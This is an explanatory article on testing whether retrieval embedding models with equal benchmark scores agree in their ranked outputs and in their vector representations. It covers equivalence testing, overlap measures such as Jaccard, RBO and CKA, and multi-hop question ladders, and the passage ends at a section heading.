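# Do retrieval models with equal benchmark scores represent content alike? How to test agreement in output and agreement in representation

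## What retrieval models compute, what a benchmark scores, and what sharing structure can mean

A retrieval model ranks the documents in a collection by their relevance to a query. Search engines and chatbots that look up passages before answering use such models. Older methods such as BM25 count the words a query and a document share. Most current models turn each text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Public benchmarks average the quality of these rankings into one score per model, and many models on the leaderboards score within a fraction of a point of one another.

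Two models with the same average score may still encode texts differently. This matters to people who want to swap one model for another, combine several, or find out whether a company built its model on someone else's. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) gives all three as reasons to compare models directly, since a small gap in score is only weak evidence that two models retrieve the same documents.

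### From a text to a ranked list

The part of the model that produces the vector is the encoder. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, describe a typical recent one. They start from a large language model, append an end marker to the text, and take the vector that the last layer computes at that marker, because a model of this type works from left to right and only the final position has the whole text behind it. They then scale the vector to length 1. The score of document $d$ for query $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors,

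$$s(q,d) = f(q)\cdot f(d) = \sum_i f_i(q)\,f_i(d),$$

which for vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them. Sorting the documents by score gives the ranked list. The operator can encode the documents in advance, so a search costs one encoding of the query plus the comparisons.

Queries and documents often go through the same encoder, but with different text around them. The Persian model in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), for instance, receives an instruction before every query but none before a document. The same sentence therefore has one vector as a query and another as a document, and anyone who compares two models has to decide which vector to use.

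Developers train the encoder contrastively: they show it a query, one relevant document $d^+$ and a set of irrelevant ones $d^-_i$, and adjust its weights so that the relevant document outscores the rest. The usual loss is InfoNCE,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(q,d_i^-)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how heavily small differences in score count. Shrestha and colleagues use 0.01, at which a lead of 0.05 in score makes the relevant document's term about 150 times as large as its rival's.

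This loss depends on the vectors only through the scores. Applying the same rotation to all query and document vectors leaves every score unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favor any particular set of axes, and two encoders trained from different starting points can reach the same loss with different coordinates.

### What the benchmark number measures

A retrieval benchmark consists of queries, a collection of documents, and labels that mark which documents are relevant to which query. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first k results. It disregards their order within those k. The more common measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, state the standard definition:

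$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{G(d_r)}{\log_2(r+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{DCG@}k \text{ of the ideal order}}.$$

$G(d_r)$ is the gain of the document at rank $r$. It is 1 if the document is relevant and 0 if not, or the document's grade if the labels are graded. A document without a label counts as 0, so a model gets no credit for retrieving a relevant document that the annotators never saw. Some papers, including *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025), replace $G$ with $2^G-1$, which gives the same values when the labels are binary.

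Suppose a model ranks a collection of five documents in the order A, B, C, D, E, and only B and E are relevant. Recall@3 is 1/2 and recall@5 is 1. The DCG is $1/\log_2 3 + 1/\log_2 6 = 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018$. The ideal order puts B and E first, which gives a DCG of $1 + 0.631 = 1.631$. Ranks six to ten are empty, so nDCG@10 is $1.018/1.631 = 0.624$. Twelve of the 120 possible orders put the relevant documents at ranks 2 and 5, and all twelve score 0.624.

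The best-known collection of such tests is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Its current English version has 41 tasks (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *MMTEB*), of which only ten are retrieval datasets (*Reasoning Quality Matters*, 2026). Measures for the other tasks include accuracy for classification, V-measure for clustering, and rank correlation with human judgments for sentence similarity (*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, 2026). Two models can therefore have the same MTEB average but differ in retrieval. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a language model and the embedding model Octen-8B score 77.6 and 77.2 overall on a set of MTEB tasks, although language models as a group lead on retrieval and embedding models lead on classification.

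BRIGHT is harder and contains only retrieval tasks. Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) built it from 1,384 queries in 12 datasets, choosing queries for which shared words or a shared topic are not enough to identify the relevant documents. Seven datasets come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, two concern programming, and three concern mathematics, where a document can count as relevant because it uses the same theorem as the solution. *Reasoning Quality Matters* reports that Octen-Embedding-4B averages 61.2 on MTEB's English retrieval datasets and 17.8 on BRIGHT.

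In both benchmarks, the model encodes each query once and returns one list, even for the MTEB dataset HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document.

A single average over hundreds of queries discards most of what happened on them. Three of the models that Su and colleagues tested tie at 17.9 on BRIGHT:

| nDCG@10 (×100) | E5-Mistral | OpenAI | Voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
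| Average of 12 datasets | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Biology | 18.6 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Psychology | 15.8 | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| Robotics | 16.3 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| LeetCode | 28.7 | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| Theorem retrieval | 26.8 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

E5-Mistral's rank is largely due to its score on theorem retrieval, and the other two models compensate with higher scores on biology and psychology. These abilities may not belong in a single score. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) extends only the StackExchange part of BRIGHT, on the grounds that the coding and theorem parts depend too much on specialised syntax and formal logic.

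The tie also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Every dataset counts equally, although theorem retrieval has 76 queries and the largest dataset has 194. If every query counted equally instead, the averages would be roughly 18.5, 18.4 and 18.9. Other work combines results differently. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) reports one average over tasks and another over benchmarks, while Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models by Borda count, which adds up each model's placings across tasks and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

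Scores on BRIGHT have risen since 2024, and *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists a score of 27.2 for Seed-1.5-Embedding. Averages still hide differences between models. Shrestha and colleagues trained two retrievers from the Qwen3 family with the same procedure, and they averaged 62.3 and 62.4 on 13 datasets of BEIR, another retrieval benchmark. The first scores 4.4 points higher than the second on ArguAna and 3.7 points lower on TREC-COVID.

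Models may also tie partly because the measure cannot distinguish them on some queries. Schmidt and colleagues ran 14 rerankers, models that reorder a list fetched by another system, and counted the queries on which nDCG@10 was 1 for every reranker, 0 for every reranker, or equal for at least half of the pairs of rerankers. These made up 45.6% of the queries in NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR, and 30.7% of those in BRIGHT. All 14 reranked the same candidates, so the shares may differ for models that search the whole collection.

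### Seven kinds of agreement

Two models can agree in the following ways, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Equal average score. The means match and nothing else has to. If one model scores 1 on half of the queries and 0 on the rest, and the other does the reverse, both average 0.5.
2. Success on the same queries. The scores match query by query. The lists can still differ, as with the twelve orders above.
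3. Same ranked lists. Each query brings up the same documents in the same order. The scores behind the order are free: *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) gives the elementary proof that any strictly increasing change of the scores preserves the ranking. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 produce the same list as 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50.
4. Same pairwise scores. Every query–document pair gets the same number from both models. The coordinates can still be entirely different.
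5. Vectors that match after an affine map. One matrix plus one constant vector converts each of the first model's embeddings into the second's. The matrix may stretch some directions and squeeze others, so distances and angles between texts can change.
6. Vectors that match after a rotation (or a reflection). All distances and angles agree and only the axes differ.
7. Identical coordinates. The seventeenth number of a text's embedding is the same in both models, and so is every other number.

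The first four concern output and the last three concern the vectors. The list is not strictly ordered by strength where the two groups meet, because an affine relation between two models' vectors does not guarantee the same ranking. Suppose a query is at (2, 1) and two documents are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first document wins by 2 to 1. If the second coordinate of all three vectors is tripled, the scores become 2 and 9, and the second document wins, by cosine as well. A rotation is safer if queries and documents undergo the same one. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) states that, for models that match images with captions, a shared rotation preserves all scores and rankings, while rotating only one side may not. Inferring related vectors from equal output requires conditions on the texts. In their survey of such comparisons, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde,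 Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations, whereas a clear difference in output implies a difference at some layer.

Models with nearly equal benchmark scores vary in how much structure they share. Caspari and colleagues compared 19 embedding models, including three whose MTEB averages are within a tenth of a point of each other: mxbai-embed-large-v1 (64.68), UAE-Large-V1 (64.64) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (64.59). The embeddings of mxbai and UAE were almost the same up to rotation and scale, but OpenAI's model was not in their cluster. Across all the models, most pairs had a Jaccard similarity (documents in both lists divided by documents in either) below 0.5 for their top ten results, so they typically shared six documents or fewer out of ten. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) likewise found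 that leading models agreed on about half of the documents they retrieved. Overlap may be even lower in practice, because Caspari and colleagues saw it fall on their two larger collections.

### Sharing structure, up to what?

Any test of the vectors ignores some differences by design. If someone reorders a model's coordinates or rotates the whole space, few researchers would say that the model now represents texts differently, and a useful measure's value should not change. Klabunde and colleagues call two sets of vectors equivalent with respect to a class of transformations if some member of the class turns one set into the other. They call a measure invariant to the class if these transformations never change its value, and they sort the common measures by the classes to which each is invariant. The table also includes the coordinate-by-coordinate correlation that *Do Reasoning Models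 Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Differences it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation (best-correlated combinations of coordinates) | any invertible affine map | non-linear distortion |
| CKA (similarity of the two tables of pairwise similarities) | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | stretching along some directions |
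| Nearest-neighbour overlap, by cosine | rotation, uniform scaling | stretching, shift |
| Procrustes distance (gap left after the best rotation) | rotation, reflection | scaling, stretching, shift |
| Correlation of matching coordinates | shift and positive scaling of each coordinate | rotation, reordering |

Whether two models share structure depends on which differences the measure ignores. A measure that ignores too few will treat a rotated copy of a model as a different model, while one that ignores too many will find agreement between any two models. Klabunde and colleagues relay an objection from Kornblith and co-authors about the second problem. When vectors have more dimensions than there are texts in the test, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map rates all full-rank sets of vectors as equivalent. This would happen in a test of a thousand texts with SFR-Embedding-Mistral,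 which has 4,096 dimensions and was at the top of MTEB when Caspari and colleagues ran their study.

Chan and colleagues compared two embedding models that looked similar by one measure of representation and less similar by another. They used the same recipe to build one from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and the other from a version of that model with prolonged further training by reinforcement learning. The two scored 46.19 and 46.25 on multilingual MTEB. On BRIGHT they scored 9.02 and 9.47, a gap that barely varied over three training runs, so their performance there was not quite equal. CKA, which compares the global arrangement of the vectors, was high, but the average overlap of their ten nearest neighbours, a local measure, was 0.474. Chan and colleagues took both measurements on the vectors of single tokens at every layer, and the finished text embeddings might agree more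 or less than that.

### Linear maps and probes

A linear map converts one model's vectors into the other's. Given the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of the same text in two models, researchers fit a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $c$ such that $y \approx xM + c$, usually by least squares over many texts, and then check the fit on held-out texts. Including $c$ makes the map affine. If $M$ may only rotate or reflect, it is a Procrustes map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) recounts that the idea comes from embeddings of single words, which researchers first linked by an unrestricted matrix and later, following Xing and co-authors, by a rotation. An unrestricted matrix can also connect models of different widths, such as mxbai with 1,024 dimensions and text-embedding-3-large with 3,072. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that if a linear map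 suffices to align two embeddings, the semantic relationships in them are essentially the same. This is right for a rotation but too strong for a general matrix, which can stretch the space and change which texts are neighbours.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor, usually linear, trained to predict a property of a text from a frozen model's vectors. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes $x\cdot w + b$, where $x$ is the text's vector, and predicts yes if the result is positive. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so if the probe does well on new texts, the property can be read from the vectors with a weighted sum. This doesn't show that the model's rankings depend on the property. Retrieval has nearly the same form as a linear probe, because it scores each document by the dot product of its vector with the query vector, which plays the role of $w$. A probe's weights are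 specific to one model's axes, so they would generally fail on a rotated copy of the vectors, even though rotation loses no information. Chan and colleagues nevertheless trained a probe for news topics on one of their models and found that it still worked on the other without any map between them. This suggests that the two models largely share axes, which is to be expected because one was derived from the other.

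## Confirming the tie and comparing results query by query

Researchers need evidence that two models are equally good before asking what those models share. Leaderboard scores are weak evidence, partly because they often come from different setups. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 retrieval models in a single framework and could compare 109 of the resulting scores with published ones. Of those 109 scores, 33 differed from the published score by at least two standard errors. Likely causes included differences in model version and in whether document titles were indexed.

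The wording of the prompt also affects scores. KaLM-Embedding scored 0.09 lower on BEIR than its developers had reported, which Velev and Spitz attribute mainly to the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) also found that scores on embedding benchmarks shift with the prompt. A manual check of 100 of its machine-generated prompts found all of them acceptable, so badly written prompts are unlikely to explain the shifts. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same queries and documents for both, with each model's prompt fixed beforehand.

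### Testing for a tie

The test begins with a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference in score that one would still call a tie. Let $d_i$ be model A's nDCG@10 on query $i$ minus model B's, $\bar d$ the mean of these differences over $n$ queries, and $s_d$ their standard deviation. The 90% confidence interval for the true difference is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The models tie if the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. This procedure is called TOST (two one-sided tests) because it amounts to rejecting, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that A is better by $\Delta$ or more and the hypothesis that B is better by $\Delta$ or more. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and makes a tie harder to establish.

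Many papers instead run an ordinary significance test, find no significant difference and treat the models as equal. But an ordinary test assumes there is no difference, and it can fail to reject that assumption simply because there are too few queries. Suppose A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 2. The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 6.9, so the difference is not significant, yet A could be almost 7 points better. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to null results from a cancer biology replication project and found that 11 of the studies were inconclusive, providing evidence neither for an effect nor for its absence.

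A tie doesn't require a difference of zero either. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The mean difference was 0.115, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so one model was probably slightly better, but by less than the margin.

The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points. For a retrieval model, a sensible margin might be the smallest gain that would justify re-encoding the whole collection. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval defeats the purpose, because some margin will always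 be wide enough to contain it.

The test should pair the two models' scores on each query, as above, because some queries are hard for every model. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) gives the same reason for why paired tests are standard when two systems run on the same collection. *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation* (2025) is a precedent for equivalence testing of ranking models, but it describes the two sets of per-query scores as independent samples. Its printed formula also sets the margin to a percentage of the difference between the two means, which can't work because the difference is larger than the margin at any percentage below 100. The margin could instead be a percentage of one model's score.

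Benchmarks like BRIGHT average over datasets rather than queries, so the confidence interval for the difference must also weight datasets equally. With $K$ datasets, the standard error of the average difference is $\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2/n_k}$, where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences in dataset $k$ and $n_k$ is its number of queries.

Some ties pass the test only because the task is too easy. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), a code-search benchmark with 939 queries, three models return at least one working snippet in the top ten for every query, so all three score 1.00. When only the first result counts, the best model scores 0.331. A tie at the maximum score gives little information about either model, so it is worth checking whether the tie holds at a stricter cutoff.

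A tie on one benchmark may not hold on other data. Four of the models that Velev and Spitz tested (multilingual E5, RepLLaMA, Jina v3 and Nomic Embed) score between 0.533 and 0.536 on BEIR. On LoTTE, a benchmark built from StackExchange posts, the share of queries with a relevant document in the first five results ranges from 0.716 for Nomic to 0.784 for Jina.

### Which queries each model gets right

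Suppose there are 100 queries with one relevant document each, and each model finds that document for 70 queries. The models may succeed on the same 70 queries, or they could share as few as 40 successes if no query defeats both models, since each fails on 30. If their successes were independent, they would be expected to share $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 49$.

The share of queries on which the models have the same outcome looks high even under independence. Both would succeed on 49% and both would fail on 9%, for an expected agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

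$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the expected one, here 0.58. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that independence predicts, and negative below that.

| Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Both fail | Same outcome | Kappa | 90% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.43 | ±12.8 |
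| 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 0.58 | 0 | ±10.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.52 | ±7.4 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 1 | ±0 |

The last column shows how the tie depends on the agreement. All four pairs have identical scores, but the more often the models disagree on single queries, the less certain it is that they would still be level on new ones. With a margin of 2 points, 100 queries are far too few for any of the first three rows. Even the pair with 60 shared successes would need roughly 1,350 queries, assuming that the observed difference stayed at exactly zero. (The zero in the last row is an artefact of the formula. A hundred queries without a disagreement are still compatible with a disagreement rate of about 3%.)

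A positive kappa is weak evidence that the two models have anything specific in common, because it can arise when some queries are easy for any competent model. If 40 of the 100 queries are that easy and each model has an even chance on the other 60, both still average 70. Even if their successes on the hard queries are unrelated, they share $40 + 15 = 55$ successes, and kappa is 0.29. One way to allow for this is to compute kappa between each of the two models and a third model of similar strength but different origin. Agreement within the pair is interesting if it clearly exceeds their agreement with the third model.

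### Comparing the lists

Success on a query depends only on the relevant documents, so two models that both fail may have returned the same wrong documents or entirely different ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the returned lists. The two simplest measures for lists $A$ and $B$ are Jaccard similarity, defined earlier, and the overlap coefficient, $|A\cap B|/\min(|A|,|B|)$.

If both lists have the same length, the overlap coefficient $o$ is the share of documents in common, and Jaccard equals $o/(2-o)$. Lists that share half their documents have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, and the two numbers are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

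Neither takes account of order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does. It computes the overlap of the first document, of the first two, of the first three and so on, and averages these with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each rank:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{r=1}^{\infty} p^{\,r-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:r}\cap B_{1:r}|}{r}.$$

Here $A_{1:r}$ is the set of the first $r$ documents in $A$. A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the list, so a reported RBO means little without its $p$. Kendall's tau compares only the order of the documents that both lists contain. It is the share of document pairs that the lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order.

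The lists V, W, X, Y, Z and W, V, X, S, T share three documents, which gives an overlap coefficient of 0.6 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. The overlaps at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.6. RBO is 0.65 with $p = 0.9$, rescaled so that identical lists of five would score 1. Tau for the three shared documents is 0.33, because V and W are swapped while the other two pairs are in the same order.

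All of these measures need a null baseline. Two random lists of $k$ documents from a collection of $N$ share a fraction $k/N$ on average. Lists from real models overlap more than that even when the queries differ, because some documents are retrieved for many queries. A stricter baseline therefore compares A's list for one query with B's list for another, drawn at random.

The earlier finding that leading models agreed on about half of their results comes from an experiment in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* that compared bge-base-en-v1.5, e5-base-v2 and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Each model retrieved its top 50 documents for each of 100 queries, from a set of 5,000 documents in MS MARCO, a dataset of web search queries and passages. The search was exact and used full numerical precision, so approximation in the search software did not add to the disagreement.

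| Pair | Overlap coefficient | RBO | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.384 |
| BGE and Qwen | 0.454 | 0.486 | 0.338 |
| E5 and Qwen | 0.432 | 0.474 | 0.322 |

The models' lists overlap far more than random lists, which would share 1%, but they differ far more than one model's results differ from its own. Repeated runs of the same model gave identical results, and when the researchers added 1,980 documents to a collection of about 7,920, roughly 80% of the original top 50 remained, in unchanged order. A tau of 0.384 means that BGE and E5 put about 69% of pairs of shared documents in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement varied widely between queries. On some, RBO was near 0.2, while on others the lists were much more alike.

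The numbers are less informative about tied models than they look. Two of the three rows involve Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model that was not trained for retrieval, rather than the embedding model from the same family. The third row compares two embedding models, BGE and E5, but their MTEB averages of 63.55 and 61.5 are too far apart to count as a tie.

The earlier comparison by Caspari and colleagues is closer to our question because it includes mxbai, UAE and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose MTEB averages are nearly equal. For each dataset, they split the documents into 256-token chunks, retrieved the top ten chunks with each model, and averaged the Jaccard similarity between models' results over 25 queries.

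| Top-10 Jaccard | NFCorpus | SciFact | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai and UAE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| mxbai and OpenAI | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| UAE and OpenAI | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

On NFCorpus, a medical dataset, mxbai and UAE share about nine results out of ten, but each shares fewer than five out of ten with OpenAI's model. This difference could not be predicted from the benchmark scores. The sample of queries is small, though, and an MTEB average includes tasks other than retrieval, so even these models may not be tied in the sense defined above.

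The size of the collection also affects how much the results overlap. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and text-embedding-3-large have a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 on SciFact, which has about 5,000 documents, and 0.18 on TREC-COVID, which has 171,000. A similarity of 0.18 means that the models share about three of their top ten results. The datasets also differ in subject, but a larger collection has more documents that are almost equally close to the query, so small differences between models decide which ones rank in the top ten.

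### Failures and what a second model adds

Velev and Spitz have since compared failures across many more models. For each model and dataset, they ranked the queries by the position of the first relevant document and took the worst 10%. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of these sets for each pair of models. Two random sets would score about 0.05. On MS MARCO, pairs of general-purpose embedding models score about 0.5, so roughly two thirds of one model's hardest queries are also among the other's.

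Three of the weakest models, SPARTA, DPR and SimCSE, score about 0.1 with most others. This may be partly an artefact. All queries without a relevant document in the top 1,000 receive the same rank, so if a weak model has more of them than fit into its worst 10%, the tie-breaking rule determines which ones count. The result for the stronger models is more useful. Pairs of them share many failures, but about a third of each model's hardest queries are not among the other's hardest.

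If two models fail on different queries, combining them should help. The simplest way is concatenation, which joins the two vectors of a text end to end. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine between a joined query and a joined document is

$$\frac{f(q)\cdot f(d) + g(q)\cdot g(d)}{2},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders. Concatenation thus averages the models' scores. Joining a model to a rotated copy of itself changes nothing, so any gain must come from differences in the scores.

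In *Compressed Concatenation of Small Embedding Models*, Ben Ayad, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) tested joined models on six retrieval datasets. Two models with nearly equal averages, gte-small (0.494) and bge-small (0.491), averaged 0.501 when joined. The joined model beat both on three datasets and scored between them on the other three. Joining Arctic-m (0.507) and bge-small gave a larger gain, with an average of 0.520. But adding e5-small (0.443) to a better model lowered its average from 0.506 to 0.504.

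These gains have no confidence intervals, and 0.7 points is small. Averaging can also help simply because it cancels some of the random error in each model. A fair control would combine two training runs of the same model. If that brings as large a gain as combining two different models, the gain is not evidence that the different models have learned different things. Velev and Spitz advise choosing models to combine by how much their measured failures overlap, since a difference in architecture turned out to be a poor guide.

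Two models can rank every document identically and still spread their scores differently. In an average of their scores, the model with the wider spread has more influence. A cutoff such as "keep everything above 0.7" can also return very different numbers of documents from the two models. Anyone comparing two models should therefore compare ranks before raw scores. *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces* (2026) deliberately changes the scale by fitting a curve that never decreases, from cosines to human judgments of similarity. This makes the scores meaningful as absolute values and preserves their order, except where the curve is flat and different scores become equal.

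### Missing labels and near-duplicates

Much of this disagreement could be harmless. Unlabelled documents earn no credit, so when two models return equally good answers, one can be marked as a success and the other as a failure. Overlap between lists doesn't depend on labels, but it can also overstate disagreement because it counts different copies of the same passage as different results. In the experiment by Caspari and colleagues, two neighbouring chunks of one document would also count as different results. The high overlap between mxbai and UAE on the same chunks doesn't rule out this problem, since two nearly identical models would also pick the same copy.

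Missing labels can be filled in by judging the documents that only one model returned. With 100 queries, ten results per query from each model, and half of those results shared, this takes 1,000 judgments. The judging can sometimes be automated. *ExecRetrieval*, for example, runs the retrieved code to see whether it works.

Two models that retrieve few of the same documents may still retrieve the same information. To account for near-duplicates, one can group documents with almost the same content and count groups instead of documents. *RARE* (2026), a framework for collections with many similar documents, such as financial and legal collections, measures what fraction of the required information the top results contain.

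A top-ten comparison counts a document at rank 10 in one list and rank 11 in the other as a disagreement, even though the models barely differ about it. Another check is therefore to count how many of A's top ten are in B's top 50. If almost all of them are, the models disagree mainly about fine ordering. This matters for the MS MARCO experiment because most queries there have very few labelled answers, and much of a top 50 is probably irrelevant documents. Such differences in order do reflect differences between the vectors, but a user would hardly notice them.

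### From overlap to the vectors

If both models search exactly and rank by cosine, low overlap between their results means that no single rotation can relate their query and document vectors, although an affine map still could. The vectors may still be very similar by a global measure. bge-large and mxbai have a mean CKA of 0.98 across the five datasets that Caspari and colleagues used, but their top-ten Jaccard similarity on NFCorpus is only 0.60. CKA there compares only the document vectors, so some of the disagreement may come from how the models encode queries. Using documents as queries and comparing their nearest neighbours helps to separate differences in query encoding from differences in document encoding.

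We can conclude less from high overlap. BM25 and an embedding model may return the same documents for a query that contains a rare name because the query is easy, even though BM25 has no embeddings. High overlap is better evidence of similar vectors when the collection contains many close matches for every query, since models that arrange the texts differently then have more chances to return different documents. Questions that need several documents add further chances.

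## Raising the number of hops: a harder output test for tied models

Benchmarks that score one list per query mostly reward a model for finding passages that resemble the query, but some questions also need a passage that doesn't resemble it. *More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026) takes an example from HotpotQA about a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died just before the band's album *Apple* was due to come out. The question is which band this person had belonged to earlier. One passage gives the member's name, Andrew Wood, and another mentions that Wood used to sing lead in Malfunkshun. The question has little in common with the second passage because it doesn't contain Wood's name, but anyone who has read the first passage knows to search for that name.

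Such passages can rank very low. In *Association ≠ Similarity*, Dury (2026) ran the embedding model BGE-large-en-v1.5 on 7,405 HotpotQA questions that each need two passages. For 2,359 of them, the model's top five lacked at least one of the two. One needed passage, about Ron Dermer, ranked 49th, and another, about the New York Jets' 1964 season, ranked 90th. Across these questions, the top five contained 47% of the needed passages, or about one of the two per question.

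Two models can be equally good at finding the passage that resembles the query but differ in where they rank the linking passage. A one-hop test would show a tie, but raising the number of hops while holding everything else constant can reveal the difference. "Hop-count ladder" is a descriptive label for a set of tasks that differ only in the number of hops, not an established term. The studies below score models at increasing depth to rank them, to test a search method or to study an architecture. None uses a ladder to find out whether two tied retrieval models share structure, but their results do show how the scores of tied models diverge and what else can cause a difference in scores.

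### Building a ladder

The cleanest approach is to shorten one chain of facts step by step. Suppose four documents state that Ana Reis wrote the novel *Grey Water*, that Reis was born in Velmor, that the river Osk runs through Velmor, and that the Osk flows into Lake Tarn (all invented). They yield four questions with the same answer:

1. Into which lake does the Osk flow?
2. Into which lake does the river through Velmor flow?
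3. Into which lake does the river through Ana Reis's birthplace flow?
4. Into which lake does the river through the birthplace of the author of *Grey Water* flow?

The collection, the form of the question and the type of answer stay the same, so little changes except the number of hops and the length of the questions. Adding a neutral clause to the shorter questions would show whether length alone lowers the scores.

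A multi-hop question doesn't work as intended if a model can find the last document without following the hops. If Lake Tarn is the only lake in the collection, for example, the word "lake" is enough. One can test for such shortcuts by replacing the starting name with something vague, such as "the author of a novel", and checking whether a third model still retrieves the last document. If it does, the question should be removed. Using one of the two compared models for this check would bias the test against that model, because it would remove questions that the model answers easily.

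*RARE* uses a language model to write its questions and discards any that fail one of five checks. Two of the checks test whether the question requires all of the intended facts and whether it gives away an intermediate answer. Human reviewers found flaws in 12 of 120 questions that had passed. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (Chen, Zhou and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter method for image search. It specifies which objects appear in which picture, runs a program to confirm that exactly one chain of pictures satisfies the query, and only then generates the pictures.

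The score should be 1 if the model retrieves every needed document and 0 otherwise, because partial credit hides failures to retrieve the full set. On a two-hop question, a model that ranks the first document at the top and misses the second still gets an nDCG@10 of 0.61.

The two models should answer the same questions at every rung. For chain $i$, let $d_i(H)$ be model A's score minus model B's on the question with $H$ hops. The quantity of interest is how much the gap widens:

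$$w_i = d_i(4) - d_i(1), \qquad \bar w \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_w}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar w$ and $s_w$ are the mean and standard deviation over $n$ chains. This is better than finding a significant difference at four hops and none at one, because the change between the two might itself be no larger than chance.

### What independent hops predict

If a model finds each needed document with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finds all $H$ of them with probability $p^H$. Suppose that models A and B tie at 0.90 on one hop. Model A then follows the prediction for independent hops, while model B falls well below it:

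| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, $0.90^H$ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Model B's scores are consistent with finding one document 90% of the time and each further document only 67% of the time. The gap of 0.39 at four hops shows that the two models function differently on questions that the one-hop test didn't include, but it doesn't identify the cause. Model B may encode long questions poorly, or it may place the linking documents in a different part of the space. If the system searches repeatedly, model B may also make poor use of what it has already found.

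A small difference at one hop can also grow, because the prediction raises it to a power. If the one-hop scores differ by a small amount $\Delta$, the scores at $H$ hops differ by about

$$H\,p^{H-1}\,\Delta,$$

which is $2.9\,\Delta$ for $p = 0.90$ and four hops. Two models that tie within 2 points could thus differ by almost 6 points at four hops without any new difference between them. A gap of 39 points is far too large for this explanation.

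Real scores can also be above $p^H$, since some questions are easier than others. For example, a model that finds every document for 80% of the chains and has a 50% chance of finding each document for the other 20% scores 0.90 on one hop and 0.81 on four, although it has no special skill at following chains. A score below $p^H$ is more informative, because it means that the additional documents are harder to find or that retrieving some of them makes the model less likely to retrieve the others.

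### All the evidence in one list

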